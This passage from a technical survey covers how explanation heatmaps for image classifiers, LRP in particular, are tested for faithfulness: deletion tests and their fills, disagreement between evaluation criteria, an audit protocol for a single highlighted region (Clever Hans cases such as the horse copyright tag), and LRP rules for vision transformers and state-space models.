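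Rong and colleagues therefore want a fill that reveals as little as possible about which pixels were removed. Their method, Noisy Linear Imputation, estimates missing pixels from their neighbours and adds some noise. In a simplified example, two missing pixels in a row lie between pixels with values of 2 and 8. If each must equal the average of its two neighbours, they become 4 and 6. This leaves no sharp edge around the gap, and the noise makes the smooth interpolation harder to detect.

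Rong and colleagues found that with this fill they could skip the retraining without significantly changing the results, which reduced computation by 99%. They call the procedure ROAD, for "remove and debias". It also brought the MoRF and LeRF rankings of explanation methods closer together. Their main illustrations use Integrated Gradients, its variants and Guided Backpropagation rather than LRP.

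The improvement may not extend far beyond the original setting. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues evaluated eight explanation methods on six network architectures and four datasets, and ROAD ranked the methods no more consistently than simple fills did. Rankings varied widely with the architecture, dataset and test procedure, but changed little between stages of training the same network. Interpolation also has a weakness when the removed region is large, because the middle of the gap contains little except a smooth blur.

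### Realistic fills, and networks that accept gaps

Inpainting algorithms are designed to continue the surrounding picture into the gap. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review that includes LRP in its comparison, used a simple one in deletion tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Integrated Gradients produced by far the fastest initial fall in the output, but its curve then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that mislead a network, and notes that LRP and Occlusion did not have this problem. So even when a fill avoids visible artefacts, a pixel ranking can lower the output through peculiarities of the network, and the explanation whose curve falls fastest at first isn't necessarily the best.

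Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can paint much more convincing content. They aim to draw the missing pixels $X$ from the distribution that the visible pixels $x_V$ imply. The score after removal is then an average over plausible completions:

$$S(x_V) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,S(x_V, X) \mid x_V\,\big] .$$

A more realistic replacement may remove less of the evidence. If a cat's left ear is deleted, a good generator uses the rest of the cat to fill the gap with another ear. The score hardly changes, so the ear looks irrelevant even if the network responds strongly to it. This test measures what the ear adds to the information in the rest of the picture. Filling the region with something unrelated to the rest of the image measures the network's dependence on the ear more directly, but it gives the network an unfamiliar image.

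Another option is to train the network on images with one randomly chosen patch deleted, so that gaps become familiar. For a test image, the experimenter then deletes each patch in turn, records how far the output falls, and checks whether patches with more relevance cause larger falls. Because the training gaps are placed at random, the network can't infer the class from their position. The experimenter can use one trained network to test every explanation method, including LRP, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each. But the result applies to the network trained this way, so an auditor with a deployed classifier would learn about a modified copy of it. The test also deletes only one patch at a time, so it misses evidence that either of two patches could supply on its own.

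Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, can leave patches out of the sequence, so there is no fill to introduce evidence of its own. Blücher and colleagues compared this option with several fills on a transformer and found that diffusion came closest to it in both the network's output and its internal activations. This supports using diffusion as a neutral replacement, although the comparison involved no heatmaps and so didn't test LRP. Leaving patches out may not solve the mask problem either, since a transformer that receives the positions of the remaining patches can detect the shape of the gap.

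The problem is easier with synthetic images than with photographs, because the same scene can be produced with a part missing. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides a dataset of artificial birds whose individual parts can be removed, so the comparison image shows a bird without a beak rather than a bird with a grey square over its beak.

*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) alters pixels with adversarial perturbations, small changes calculated to mislead the network, instead of replacing them with a fill. Its rankings of explanation methods were more consistent across 15 combinations of dataset and architecture than those from other tests. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, ranked best of 16 methods, but in ROAR it did worse than a heatmap from a single copy. The results may conflict because the tests measure different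 things. Adversarial perturbations are designed to exploit the network's sensitivity to small changes, which favors methods built from gradients, while ROAR measures how much information about the label is left after pixels are removed.

### Forty versions of the same test

Blücher and colleagues examined how much the design of a deletion test affects its results. They combined five fills, four numbers of image regions (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and two versions of ResNet-50 to make 40 tests. The fills were the average colour, a colour sampled from the image, patches from a random training image, a simple inpainting algorithm and a diffusion model. Each test ranked LRP, gradient size, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, noise-averaged versions of two of these, and random order, using 100 ImageNet photographs.

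The 40 tests produced 17 different rankings with MoRF and 23 with LeRF. Four of the tests put three common methods in these orders:

| Fill | Order of removal | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | MoRF | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradient size |
| Training image | LeRF | LRP | Gradient size | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion | MoRF | LRP | Gradient size | Integrated Gradients |
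| Diffusion | LeRF | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradient size |

Reversing the order in which pixels are removed is enough to move Integrated Gradients between first and last place. Someone who wanted to promote a particular method could often find a test that favoured it.

To compare the fills, Blücher and colleagues measure how well the network still recognises the original class when randomly chosen regions are replaced. They call this the reference out-of-model-scope score, or R-OMS. Let $x_{\pi,s}$ be the image after $s$ of its $n$ regions have been replaced in the random order $\pi$, and let $f_c$ be the probability of the originally predicted class. The score is essentially the average height of the random deletion curve:

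$$R = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n} f_c(x_{\pi,s})\right].$$

A high $R$ means that the network can still use the rest of the image. Diffusion had the highest values, and patches from training images had low ones. Those patches look natural on their own but don't match the rest of the photograph. The choice of fill affected $R$ most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

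A fill that is harmless to one network can disrupt another that wasn't trained on similar images. Only one of the two ResNet-50s was trained on heavily altered images. It often classified photographs correctly even when plain colour covered much of them, while the other quickly failed as pixels were covered. People can't predict a network's response from how an altered image looks. The best fill also depended on region size, with plain fills working better on a few large regions and inpainting and diffusion working better on many small ones.

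However, $R$ doesn't separate the three faults, because it measures how much support for the original class survives, whatever the reason. A diffusion model that repaints the cat raises $R$, as does a mask whose outline leaks the class. Blücher and colleagues found that regions following object outlines raised $R$ for the plain fills, which they connect with this leakage. A high value therefore shows that the network still recognises the class, but not that the fill removed the evidence cleanly.

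### Why the two orders belong together

$R$ also explains much of the disagreement between rankings. A random heatmap gives a curve with average height $R$ in either order. Let $A_{\mathrm{MoRF}}$ and $A_{\mathrm{LeRF}}$ be the average heights of the curves for a particular heatmap. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the heatmap's possible advantage over random order has a limit in each direction:

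$$R - A_{\mathrm{MoRF}} \le R, \qquad A_{\mathrm{LeRF}} - R \le 1 - R .$$

If a harsh fill gives $R = 0.1$, even a perfect heatmap can improve on random order by only 0.1 in the MoRF test. The network fails almost immediately whichever regions are removed first, so the test can barely distinguish good heatmaps from bad ones. In the LeRF test, the improvement can be up to 0.9. With a gentle fill that gives $R = 0.8$, the limits are 0.8 for MoRF and 0.2 for LeRF. In the experiments, the MoRF curves of different methods were further apart when $R$ was high (a correlation of 0.88), and the LeRF curves were further apart when it was low (−0.92).

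Adding the two advantages removes $R$ from the result:

$$(R - A_{\mathrm{MoRF}}) + (A_{\mathrm{LeRF}} - R) = A_{\mathrm{LeRF}} - A_{\mathrm{MoRF}} .$$

Blücher and colleagues call this the symmetric relevance gain (SRG). It is the area between the two curves, with an upper limit of 1 for every fill and an expected value of 0 for a random heatmap. The 40 tests gave only seven different SRG rankings, which differed in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. For LRP, the variance across the 40 tests was 0.0110 for the MoRF advantage, 0.0128 for the LeRF advantage and 0.0005 for their sum.

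Such consistency is useful when choosing a method, but it doesn't prove that the ranking is correct, since ranking methods alphabetically would be even more consistent. The ranking is believable because it agrees with the diffusion-based MoRF test, which produces the most realistic altered images and can distinguish between the methods.

For the standard ResNet-50, with 25 regions and simple inpainting, some of the results were:

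| Method | SRG | SRG with absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, same fill as the test | 0.47 | |
| Shapley values, average colour | 0.40 | |
| LRP | 0.35 | |
| Gradient size | | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Shapley values have an advantage because they are computed much as the test is run, by removing regions and recording the output. They still outperformed LRP when computed with a different fill from the test's, but they need many runs of the network per image, whereas LRP needs only one backward pass. LRP did best among the methods that assign values to individual pixels.

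LRP-0 can't have produced this success, because in ReLU networks it equals gradient times input, which was barely better than random. Ignoring the signs of its values improved the result from 0.05 to 0.19, probably because each of the 25 regions contains about 2,000 pixels, and positive and negative values largely cancel when averaged over so many. For this network and these large regions, the sign of a region's average LRP-0 value seems to be poor evidence of whether the region supported the class, although pixel flipping with LRP-0 worked well on handwritten digits.

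### When criteria contradict each other

Even with the fill and the images fixed, two reasonable tests of faithfulness can give different heatmaps the best score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, divide a test into three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs given to the model. The assessment determines which response counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation combines the assessments into one number, for example by averaging. They show that eight published criteria fit this description exactly. ROAR is outside its scope because it changes the model.

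AOPC, for example, averages the signed fall in the class score between the original image and images missing the top-ranked regions. The prediction gap on important features, another of the eight criteria, also perturbs the top-ranked features but averages the absolute change in the score. A region whose removal raises the class score therefore counts against a heatmap under AOPC and in its favour under the prediction gap, so of the two, only AOPC can test whether red regions support the class.

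The proof that criteria can disagree uses a score on four features that can each be present or absent. With all four present, the score is 20. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. With only two features present, the relevant scores are 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. The proof compares three explanations under three criteria. Infidelity is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict the effects of single removals. Sufficiency is the fall in score when only an explanation's top two features are kept, and comprehensiveness is the fall when only those two are removed.

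| Attributions to features 1–4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best under one criterion, and any two criteria rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its top two features alone give a score of only 1. The score is not especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers it. The criteria disagree because the features interact. If each feature added a fixed amount to the score, attributions equal to those amounts would be best under all three criteria.

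Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but the same list of attributions could be read as predictions of the effects of removing features, as a ranking, or as a selection of features that suffice for the decision. There is then no single correct criterion, and the purpose of the explanation should determine which one to use.

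They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to people whose credit applications they reject. One bank's method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and names the factors that contributed most to the difference. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval threshold, rather than the more favourable profile used in an illustration of the bank's method, because the notice should show where the application fell short of qualifying. The reference profile corresponds to the fill in an image. Someone who asks whether a watermark influenced a classifier wants to compare the photograph with the same photograph without the watermark, so a grey rectangle is a poor fill.

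 A bare AOPC or SRG has no definite meaning without the choices behind it.

### What a test result has to state

A report can organize those choices by the three components. For the comparisons, it should state the network and whether its training included altered images, the size and shape of the regions, the fill, the order of removal and whether the ranking kept the sign of the relevance. For the assessment, it should state whether the test recorded a class score, a probability or a margin, and whether it counted only falls or changes in either direction. For the aggregation, it should give the number of images, how much of each image the test removed, the spread of the results and the result for random removal with the same regions and fill.

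"LRP scored 0.35" is therefore hard to interpret. A fuller statement is that, on a standard ResNet-50 with 25 regions and simple inpainting, the LeRF curve for the predicted class's probability was on average 0.35 above the MoRF curve, compared with 0 for random order. That is good evidence that the LRP heatmaps ranked large regions usefully for this network, but readers also need to know the propagation rule to interpret the colours.

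## Testing one highlighted region in one image

An explanation method can rank regions well over thousands of photographs and still give a misleading heatmap for the next one. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) describes barely visible changes, made deliberately to photographs so that each one's heatmap resembled that of a different image. One photograph of a dog ended up with the heatmap of a cat. The paper tested six explanation methods, including LRP with the z-plus rule, on VGG-16 with 100 ImageNet images per method. The network's predicted class never changed, and the median change in its output was of the order of 0.001 for every method.

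The original dog photograph and the altered one look alike and produce nearly the same output, but their heatmaps highlight different places. If covering the dog's head lowers the score equally in both, at least one heatmap is wrong about the effect of removing the head. The method's average AOPC can't show which heatmap is wrong, so someone has to cover the head and run the network again.

Most auditors don't face tampered photographs, but ordinary networks have the property that makes the tampering possible. A ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, so a small change to an image can cross many such corners and change the gradient abruptly. Dombrowski and colleagues prove, for gradients, that smoother neurons limit how far an explanation can change between nearby images with the same output. They therefore replace each ReLU, only while computing the explanation, with the softplus function

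$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta t}\right),$$

which follows the ReLU closely when $\beta$ is large and rounds off the corner when it is small. With $\beta$ around 1, they recovered the original heatmaps for all six methods. An auditor can make the same check cheaply and be suspicious of a red region that disappears. A region that survives is stable, but it may still have had no effect on the score.

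Someone could also tamper with the network. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues that adversarial training can manipulate a model's explanations arbitrarily. Real photographs occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, roughly a surface within it. A network's outputs on that surface don't determine its slopes at right angles to the surface, so two networks can agree on every real photograph and have very different gradients. This affects removal tests too, because a photograph with a grey rectangle probably lies off the surface, where the two networks' outputs can also differ. A removal effect that appears with only one crude fill is therefore weak evidence.

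### The copyright tag on the horse photographs

The best-known test of a single highlighted region comes from *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), which compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007. A Fisher vector classifier measures edge patterns in many small patches and summarises how they differ from typical patches, both for the whole image and for seven parts of it. A linear classifier then weighs the summaries. The study compared the two using average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain a class above those that don't. The deep network had a clear lead over all 20 classes (72.12% to 59.99%), but the two seemed about equally good at recognising horses (81.60% to 80.45%).

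In the heatmaps for "horse", the deep network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay almost entirely on a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About one in five of the dataset's horse photographs had such a tag at the bottom or bottom left, and nobody had noticed when the benchmark was set up.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the full set of edits:

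| Image | Fisher vector classifier |
|---|---|
| Horse photograph with its tag | Horse |
| Same photograph, tag edited out | No horse |
| Sports car on a green meadow | No horse |
| Same picture, tag pasted in | Horse |

The Fisher vector system has a separate detector for each class, which accepts an image if its score is above a threshold. Removing the tag therefore took the horse score from above the threshold to below it, and pasting the tag into the car picture did the reverse. These results show the direction of the effect and that it was large enough to change the decision, but not how many points the horse score moved or its margin over the car score. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the second edit as changing the prediction from "car" to "horse", but with separate detectors, the horse score can cross its threshold without any change in the car score.

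The deep network's decision on the horse photograph stayed virtually the same without the tag. This is a useful control because it shows that a classifier could still recognise the horse after the edit. The edit could still have damaged the photograph in a way that affected only the Fisher vector classifier.

Inserting the tag elsewhere helps with that remaining doubt. Pasting it into a picture of a car is also a clumsy edit, but general damage is unlikely to raise the score for "horse". Removal shows that the classification of this photograph as a horse depended on the tag, while insertion shows that the tag can raise the "horse" score even without a horse in the picture.

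But the car stood on a green meadow, and grass may itself count in favour of "horse", so the tag might not have been enough against a different background, such as a kitchen. Both edits are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often a tag would change the decision.

*Analyzing Classifiers* reports that removing the tag completely changes the Fisher vector heatmap, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the red in the corner vanishes and the rest of the map stays the same. This disagreement affects how to interpret the amount of relevance, because if relevance is conserved and the rest of the map stays the same, the score must fall by exactly the relevance that vanished from the corner. The stabiliser used for these heatmaps breaks conservation, so the match would be only approximate even if the rest of the map did not change.

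Lapuschkin and colleagues also found a flaw in the deep network that they had missed when looking through heatmaps by hand. They found it with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps from a whole dataset so that a person can inspect each group. One group of aeroplane heatmaps had relevance on the padding, the strips added to make a photograph square. For aeroplanes, these strips were usually plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. This is an unusually clean removal test because no padding method is more natural than another and the edit leaves the photograph itself unchanged.

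### A watermark that counts against the class

The watermarked faces in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* are a harder case, because every image has a watermark and only its opacity varies. In one version of the data, 98% of the smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98% of the others had a faint one. A ResNet-18 trained on 800 of these images reached 94% accuracy on validation images with the same imbalance. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of smile and watermark, its accuracy was 51.3% overall and 7.3% in the worst group. A classifier that used only the watermark would get 50% overall and 0% in the worst group.

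In a second version of the data, half the unsmiling faces had a bold watermark but only 2% of the smiling ones did, so 250 of the 260 bold watermarks in the 1,000 images were on unsmiling faces. A bold watermark that is evidence for "smiling" in the first version should be evidence against it in the second.

One face has a bold watermark with negative relevance for "not smiling", and the study suggests that the watermark may have caused a wrong classification. If the negative sign correctly predicts the effect of removal, fading the watermark should raise the "not smiling" score. An example with another face is consistent with this prediction. The study used a program that searches for a small, realistic change that reverses the classifier's decision. To change "not smiling" to "smiling", the program made the watermark bolder and left the mouth unchanged. This amounts to an insertion test,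 and because there are only two classes, a bolder watermark also counts against "not smiling". The test doesn't show how much the watermark contributed to the classification of the first face.

The study then added such images, labelled according to the mouth, to the training data and trained the classifier's last layer further. Accuracy on the balanced test set rose from 51.3% to 79.6%, which is more evidence that the watermark had caused the errors.

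In the first version of the data, a face without a visible watermark looks like a typical "not smiling" example. Removing a bold watermark from one of these faces therefore lowers the "smiling" score both by removing evidence for "smiling" and by adding evidence for "not smiling". Fading the watermark to half opacity tests a different effect, which will probably be smaller. Since the watermark is artificial, an experimenter can render the same face at any opacity and measure both effects.

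Grouping heatmaps didn't reliably find the exceptional faces. In the first version, SpRAy picked out 30 unsmiling faces as having bold watermarks, but only 20% of them did. An auditor has particular reason to test unsmiling faces with bold watermarks individually, because the mouth and the watermark favour different classes.

### A protocol for one region

These cases suggest the following procedure for an auditor who wants to test one red region:

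1. Write down the claim before testing: the class, a rival class, the exact region, the expected sign and what the region is compared with.
2. Remove the region with several fills.
3. Remove control regions of the same size and shape with the same fills. Include some that lie on the object but have low relevance.
4. Record the class score and its margin over the rival for every altered image.
5. Remove a region with negative relevance and check that the score rises.
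6. Insert the original region into other images.
7. Remove groups of regions together, in case one can stand in for another.

Writing down the claim first prevents an auditor from choosing the region, the rival or the fill that happens to give the best result. If the auditor tests ten irrelevant regions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

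Suppose that a classifier gives a photograph a score of 9.0 for "horse" and 6.5 for "cow", and that the heatmap for "horse" is red on a copyright tag. The auditor claims that the tag raises the horse score and its margin over "cow", compared with plain grass. Inpainting, which fills the gap with grass from nearby, is therefore the main fill. All the figures in this example are invented:

| Edit | Horse | Cow | Fall in horse score | Fall in margin |
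|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 6.5 | | |
| Tag removed, inpainting | 4.9 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Tag removed, blur | 5.3 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Tag removed, average colour | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Horse's flank removed, inpainting | 7.8 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Fence post removed, inpainting | 9.8 | 6.4 | −0.8 | −0.9 |

Removing the tag lowers the horse score with all three fills. The average colour causes the largest drop, but it also lowers the cow score most, so some of its effect probably comes from damage that affects both classes. The drop in the margin between the two scores is more consistent, between 3.4 and 3.9.

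Of the 19 control regions, the flank has the largest effect on the horse score. Removing it lowers that score by 1.2 points, even though its relevance is low. The cow score falls almost as much, so the flank seems to support both classes about equally. The largest fall in the margin between the two scores from removing any control region is 0.5.

The fence post had negative relevance (blue in the heatmap), and removing it raises the horse score by 0.8. Like the car picture, this kind of result is valuable because damage to the image alone would more often lower the score. A heatmap made with the z-plus rule can't provide such a test for a positive score, because it has no negative regions. With the Fisher vector classifier, Lapuschkin and colleagues found negative relevance on sailing boats in heatmaps for "boat", apparently because the boats hid the water and the horizon. Painting water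 over such a boat would be a good test of the heatmap, since the "boat" score should rise if the sign is right.

The auditor next pastes the tag into a photograph of a car, and the horse score rises from −2.0 to 1.3. For comparison, the auditor pastes 19 other inscriptions of the same size into the same place, and the largest rise is 0.4. The classifier therefore responds to this tag, not just any small lettering in the corner. Repeating the insertion in pictures without grass would show whether the effect depends on the background.

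Finally, the heatmap is also red on a hurdle behind the horse. To see whether the tag and the hurdle can replace each other, the auditor compares their separate and joint effects. If $\Delta$ is the fall in the score after removal, the interaction between regions $A$ and $B$ is

$$I = \Delta_{A \text{ and } B} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B .$$

Removing the tag alone lowers the score by 4.1 points, removing the hurdle alone lowers it by 0.9, and removing both lowers it by 5.2. The interaction is therefore $I = 5.2 - 4.1 - 0.9 = 0.2$, so the two contributions are nearly additive. If each removal alone had lowered the score by 0.2 but removing both had lowered it by 4.0, the interaction would have been 3.6, and testing only single regions would have missed most of the evidence.

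Testing every group is rarely practical, since even ten red regions form 1,013 groups of two or more, including 45 pairs. It is better to choose a few groups in advance and for a reason, for example a group of all the inscriptions in the picture, and compare each with control groups that have the same number of regions of the same size.

### Choosing the control regions

With inpainting, the tag costs 4.1 points and the largest of the 19 control regions costs 1.2, so the tag ranks first of 20. For $m$ control regions, the usual formula for a p-value based on ranks is

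$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls with a fall at least as large}}{m + 1},$$

which gives 1/20, or 0.05. This is the probability that the red region would rank first by chance if relevance had nothing to do with removal effects. The calculation assumes that the 20 regions are exchangeable, meaning that without a real connection between relevance and removal effects, each of them would be equally likely to come first.

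The p-value depends only on the ranks of the falls, so a fall of 1.3 would also have given 0.05. The auditor should report the sizes of the falls as well. With 19 controls the p-value cannot be below 0.05, and reaching 0.01 requires at least 99 controls.

Poorly chosen controls can make the p-value invalid. Suppose 15 of the 19 controls lie in a clear sky. Inpainting replaces sky with more sky, so removing these regions can hardly change the score, and only the red region and the other four controls have a real chance of ranking first. If relevance has no bearing on how much removing a region changes the score, and these five regions are otherwise alike, the red region ranks first one time in five, but the formula still gives 0.05. The same problem arises if the red region is on the animal and all the controls are in the background, because removing almost any part of the animal might change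 the score more than removing background does.

The test checks whether relevance is related to the effect of removing a region, so the controls can differ from the red region in relevance. If relevance is unrelated to removal effects among otherwise similar regions, choosing controls for their low relevance doesn't break exchangeability any more than choosing them at random does. The controls need to match the red region in everything else that could affect the score: size, shape, contrast, distance from the centre and how much of the region lies on the object. The auditor can list all the matching regions with low relevance and draw the controls from the list at random before running the network on any of them.

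In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) used gradient and occlusion methods, not LRP, to study networks that assign a class to each pixel. They removed the highest-ranked 20% of pixels inside the target object and, separately, the highest-ranked 20% outside it, and compared how much each removal lowered the network's confidence about the object. This is a reasonable test of whether a network depends on an object's surroundings, but the outside pixels are also highlighted, so they can't serve as low-relevance controls. The two removals also differ in size unless the object fills half the image. If the object fills a quarter, the outside removal covers three times the area. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no formal significance tests.

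In the horse example, nothing else in the photograph resembles the tag, so the controls for removal can match its size and position but probably not its sharp white letters. This makes the p-value of 0.05 for removal doubtful. The insertion test is more convincing because the auditor makes the controls. The 19 other inscriptions can match the tag's size, contrast and position, and the tag still ranks first of 20.

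Low-relevance controls also help to find evidence that a heatmap has missed. The heatmap of a tampered photograph may be colourless where the evidence is, and saturation can cause the same problem in an untampered one. If filling one control region lowers the score and the margin as much as filling the red region does, with every fill tested, the auditor should treat that control region as possible evidence and test it separately.

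### Which claims the results support

The results bear on different meanings of "positive evidence". The removal claim is about the class score and the contrast claim about the margin over a named rival:

| Result of removing the red region | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Score and margin both fall more than with matched controls, with every fill | Removal and contrast |
| Score falls more than with controls, margin doesn't | Removal only; the region helps the rival as much |
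| Score stays the same, margin falls more than with controls | Contrast only; the region holds the rival's score down |
| Score and margin fall no more than with controls | Neither; the fall may be damage |
| Score falls with one fill but not with others | Removal, compared with that fill only |
| Nothing changes alone, but the score falls when a group goes | Removal, for the group |
| Score rises with every fill | The opposite of removal |

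The accounting claim, that LRP gave the region a positive share of the score, is true in every row. A successful insertion strengthens the removal claim and extends it to other images. The removal claim can still be true if the insertion fails, because the region may affect the score only in combination with something else in the original photograph. For example, a saddle might affect the score only when it is on a horse.

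None of these results supports the data claim, that the region's content is associated with the class in the world or in the dataset. A classifier can respond to a tag that is equally common in all classes, and the wall in the suppressor example passed a removal test although its brightness did not predict the class. For the copyright tag, the evidence for the data claim came from looking through the dataset and finding that such tags appeared distinctively on photographs of horses.

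## Vision transformers and state-space models

Most of the experiments so far used convolutional networks. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers or state-space models, which contain operations that the original LRP rules don't cover. Researchers have written new rules for these operations and tested them mainly by deletion.

### How the two architectures process an image

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches (16 × 16 pixels in the common model ViT-B-16) and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In an attention layer, every token $i$ produces a key $k_i$, a value $v_i$ and a query $q_i$. The layer compares the query of token $j$ with all the keys, turns the resulting attention scores into weights with softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

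$$A_{ji} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_j = \sum_i A_{ji}\, v_i .$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The transformer also contains layers of ordinary neurons and layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the numbers in each token to give them zero mean and a fixed spread.

A state-space model goes through the tokens in sequence and keeps a running memory, the state $h_t$:

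$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .$$

*Mamba* (2023) adds a selection mechanism that makes the parameters $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input. The content of a token therefore affects how much of it enters the memory and how much of the old memory is kept. VMamba adapts this to images by scanning the grid of positions in four directions, along rows and columns, and merging the results.

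LRP-0 was designed for sums of inputs with fixed weights. These models also multiply activations by each other (attention weights by values, or $\bar A_t$ by the state), apply softmax in hidden layers, and divide activations by a measure of their own spread.

### Two times three

Suppose a network multiplies two activations, $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, to get 6. The gradient with respect to $a$ is 3, so gradient times input assigns $a$ a relevance of 3 × 2 = 6. The gradient with respect to $b$ is 2, so $b$ gets 2 × 3 = 6. The two relevances sum to 12, twice the product.

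Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, found this doubling in Mamba's gates, where the output of the state-space step is multiplied by another signal from the same input. Their remedy treats half of the product as a constant during the backward pass:

$$y = \tfrac12\, ab + \tfrac12\, [ab]_{\text{constant}} .$$

This halves both gradients, so each factor receives 3 and the total is 6 again. Treating one whole factor as a constant would also conserve relevance, but would give 6 to one factor and nothing to the other. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two options on Vim-S, a state-space image classifier, using the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves of the predicted class's score. Halving scored 4.715 and the alternative 3.592. (These areas can exceed 1 because the curves show raw scores instead of probabilities.)

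Halving restores the total of 6, but setting either factor to zero lowers the product from 6 to 0. Each factor therefore has a removal effect of 6, the value that gradient times input gave before the correction. These two effects add up to 12, so no division of 6 between the factors can match both. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines such differences between relevance and the effect of leaving out one input.

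The equal split also assumes that both factors are compared with zero. Kakati and Puhan, whose method MambaLIFT compares the image with a reference, use a more general rule. If the factors change from $a^0$ and $b^0$ by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$, then

$$R_a = b^0 \Delta a + \tfrac12 \Delta a\, \Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0 \Delta b + \tfrac12 \Delta a\, \Delta b .$$

When both reference values are 1, the product rises from 1 to 6, and the rule assigns 2 to $a$ and 3 to $b$. When both are 0, the rule assigns 3 to each.

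### Attention and normalisation

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, provide rules for the other operations as well. For the weighted average in an attention layer, they first divide the output's relevance in proportion to the terms of the sum, as LRP-epsilon does, and then split each term equally between the attention weight and the value:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji} V_{ip}\, \frac{R_{jp}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon} .$$

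Here $p$ runs over the numbers in a token, $V_{ip}$ and $O_{jp}$ are the entries of the value and the output, and $R_{jp}$ is the output's relevance. The formula for a value is the same except that the sum runs over $j$. If a token attends to two others with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are 4 and 8, the output is 3 + 2 = 5. If the output's relevance is also 5, the first weight and the first value receive 1.5 each, and the second weight and the second value receive 1 each.

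The relevance of the weights then passes back through the softmax to the attention scores. If $x_i$ are the scores, $s_i$ the resulting weights and $R_i$ the relevances of those weights, score $i$ receives

$$x_i \Big(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j\Big) .$$

This is gradient times input for the softmax. In the example, scores of 1.10 and 0 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The first score receives a relevance of 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41, and the second receives 0. The negative sign is correct because raising the first score shifts weight from the second token, whose value is 8, to the first, whose value is 4, which lowers the output.

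But the scores pass on a total relevance of −0.41, compared with the weights' 2.5. The remaining 2.91 goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that softmax gives equal, nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so some of its output doesn't come from the inputs. The choice of zero still affects the result. Shifting the scores to 0 and −1.10 leaves the weights unchanged, but the rule then assigns the −0.41 to the second score instead of the first.

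Layer normalisation causes a different problem. Scaling all the numbers in a token together barely changes the normalised result, so gradient times input adds up to almost zero. AttnLRP therefore treats the standard deviation as a constant, following earlier work by Ali and colleagues. Dividing by a constant only rescales each number, so each keeps its relevance. However, a feature that increases the standard deviation also shrinks the other features in its token, and this rule gives it no relevance for that effect.

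MambaLRP makes a similar simplification by treating $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants. It assigns relevance to a patch for what the patch adds to the memory, but not for how the patch changes the model's filtering of that content. Replacing the patch changes both, so a removal test can show effects that the propagation rule leaves out.

Vision transformers also complicate heatmaps by adding a vector to each token that encodes the patch's position. Relevance assigned to that vector doesn't belong to any pixel. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution "the missing ingredient" for explaining transformers.

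### What AttnLRP gained on images

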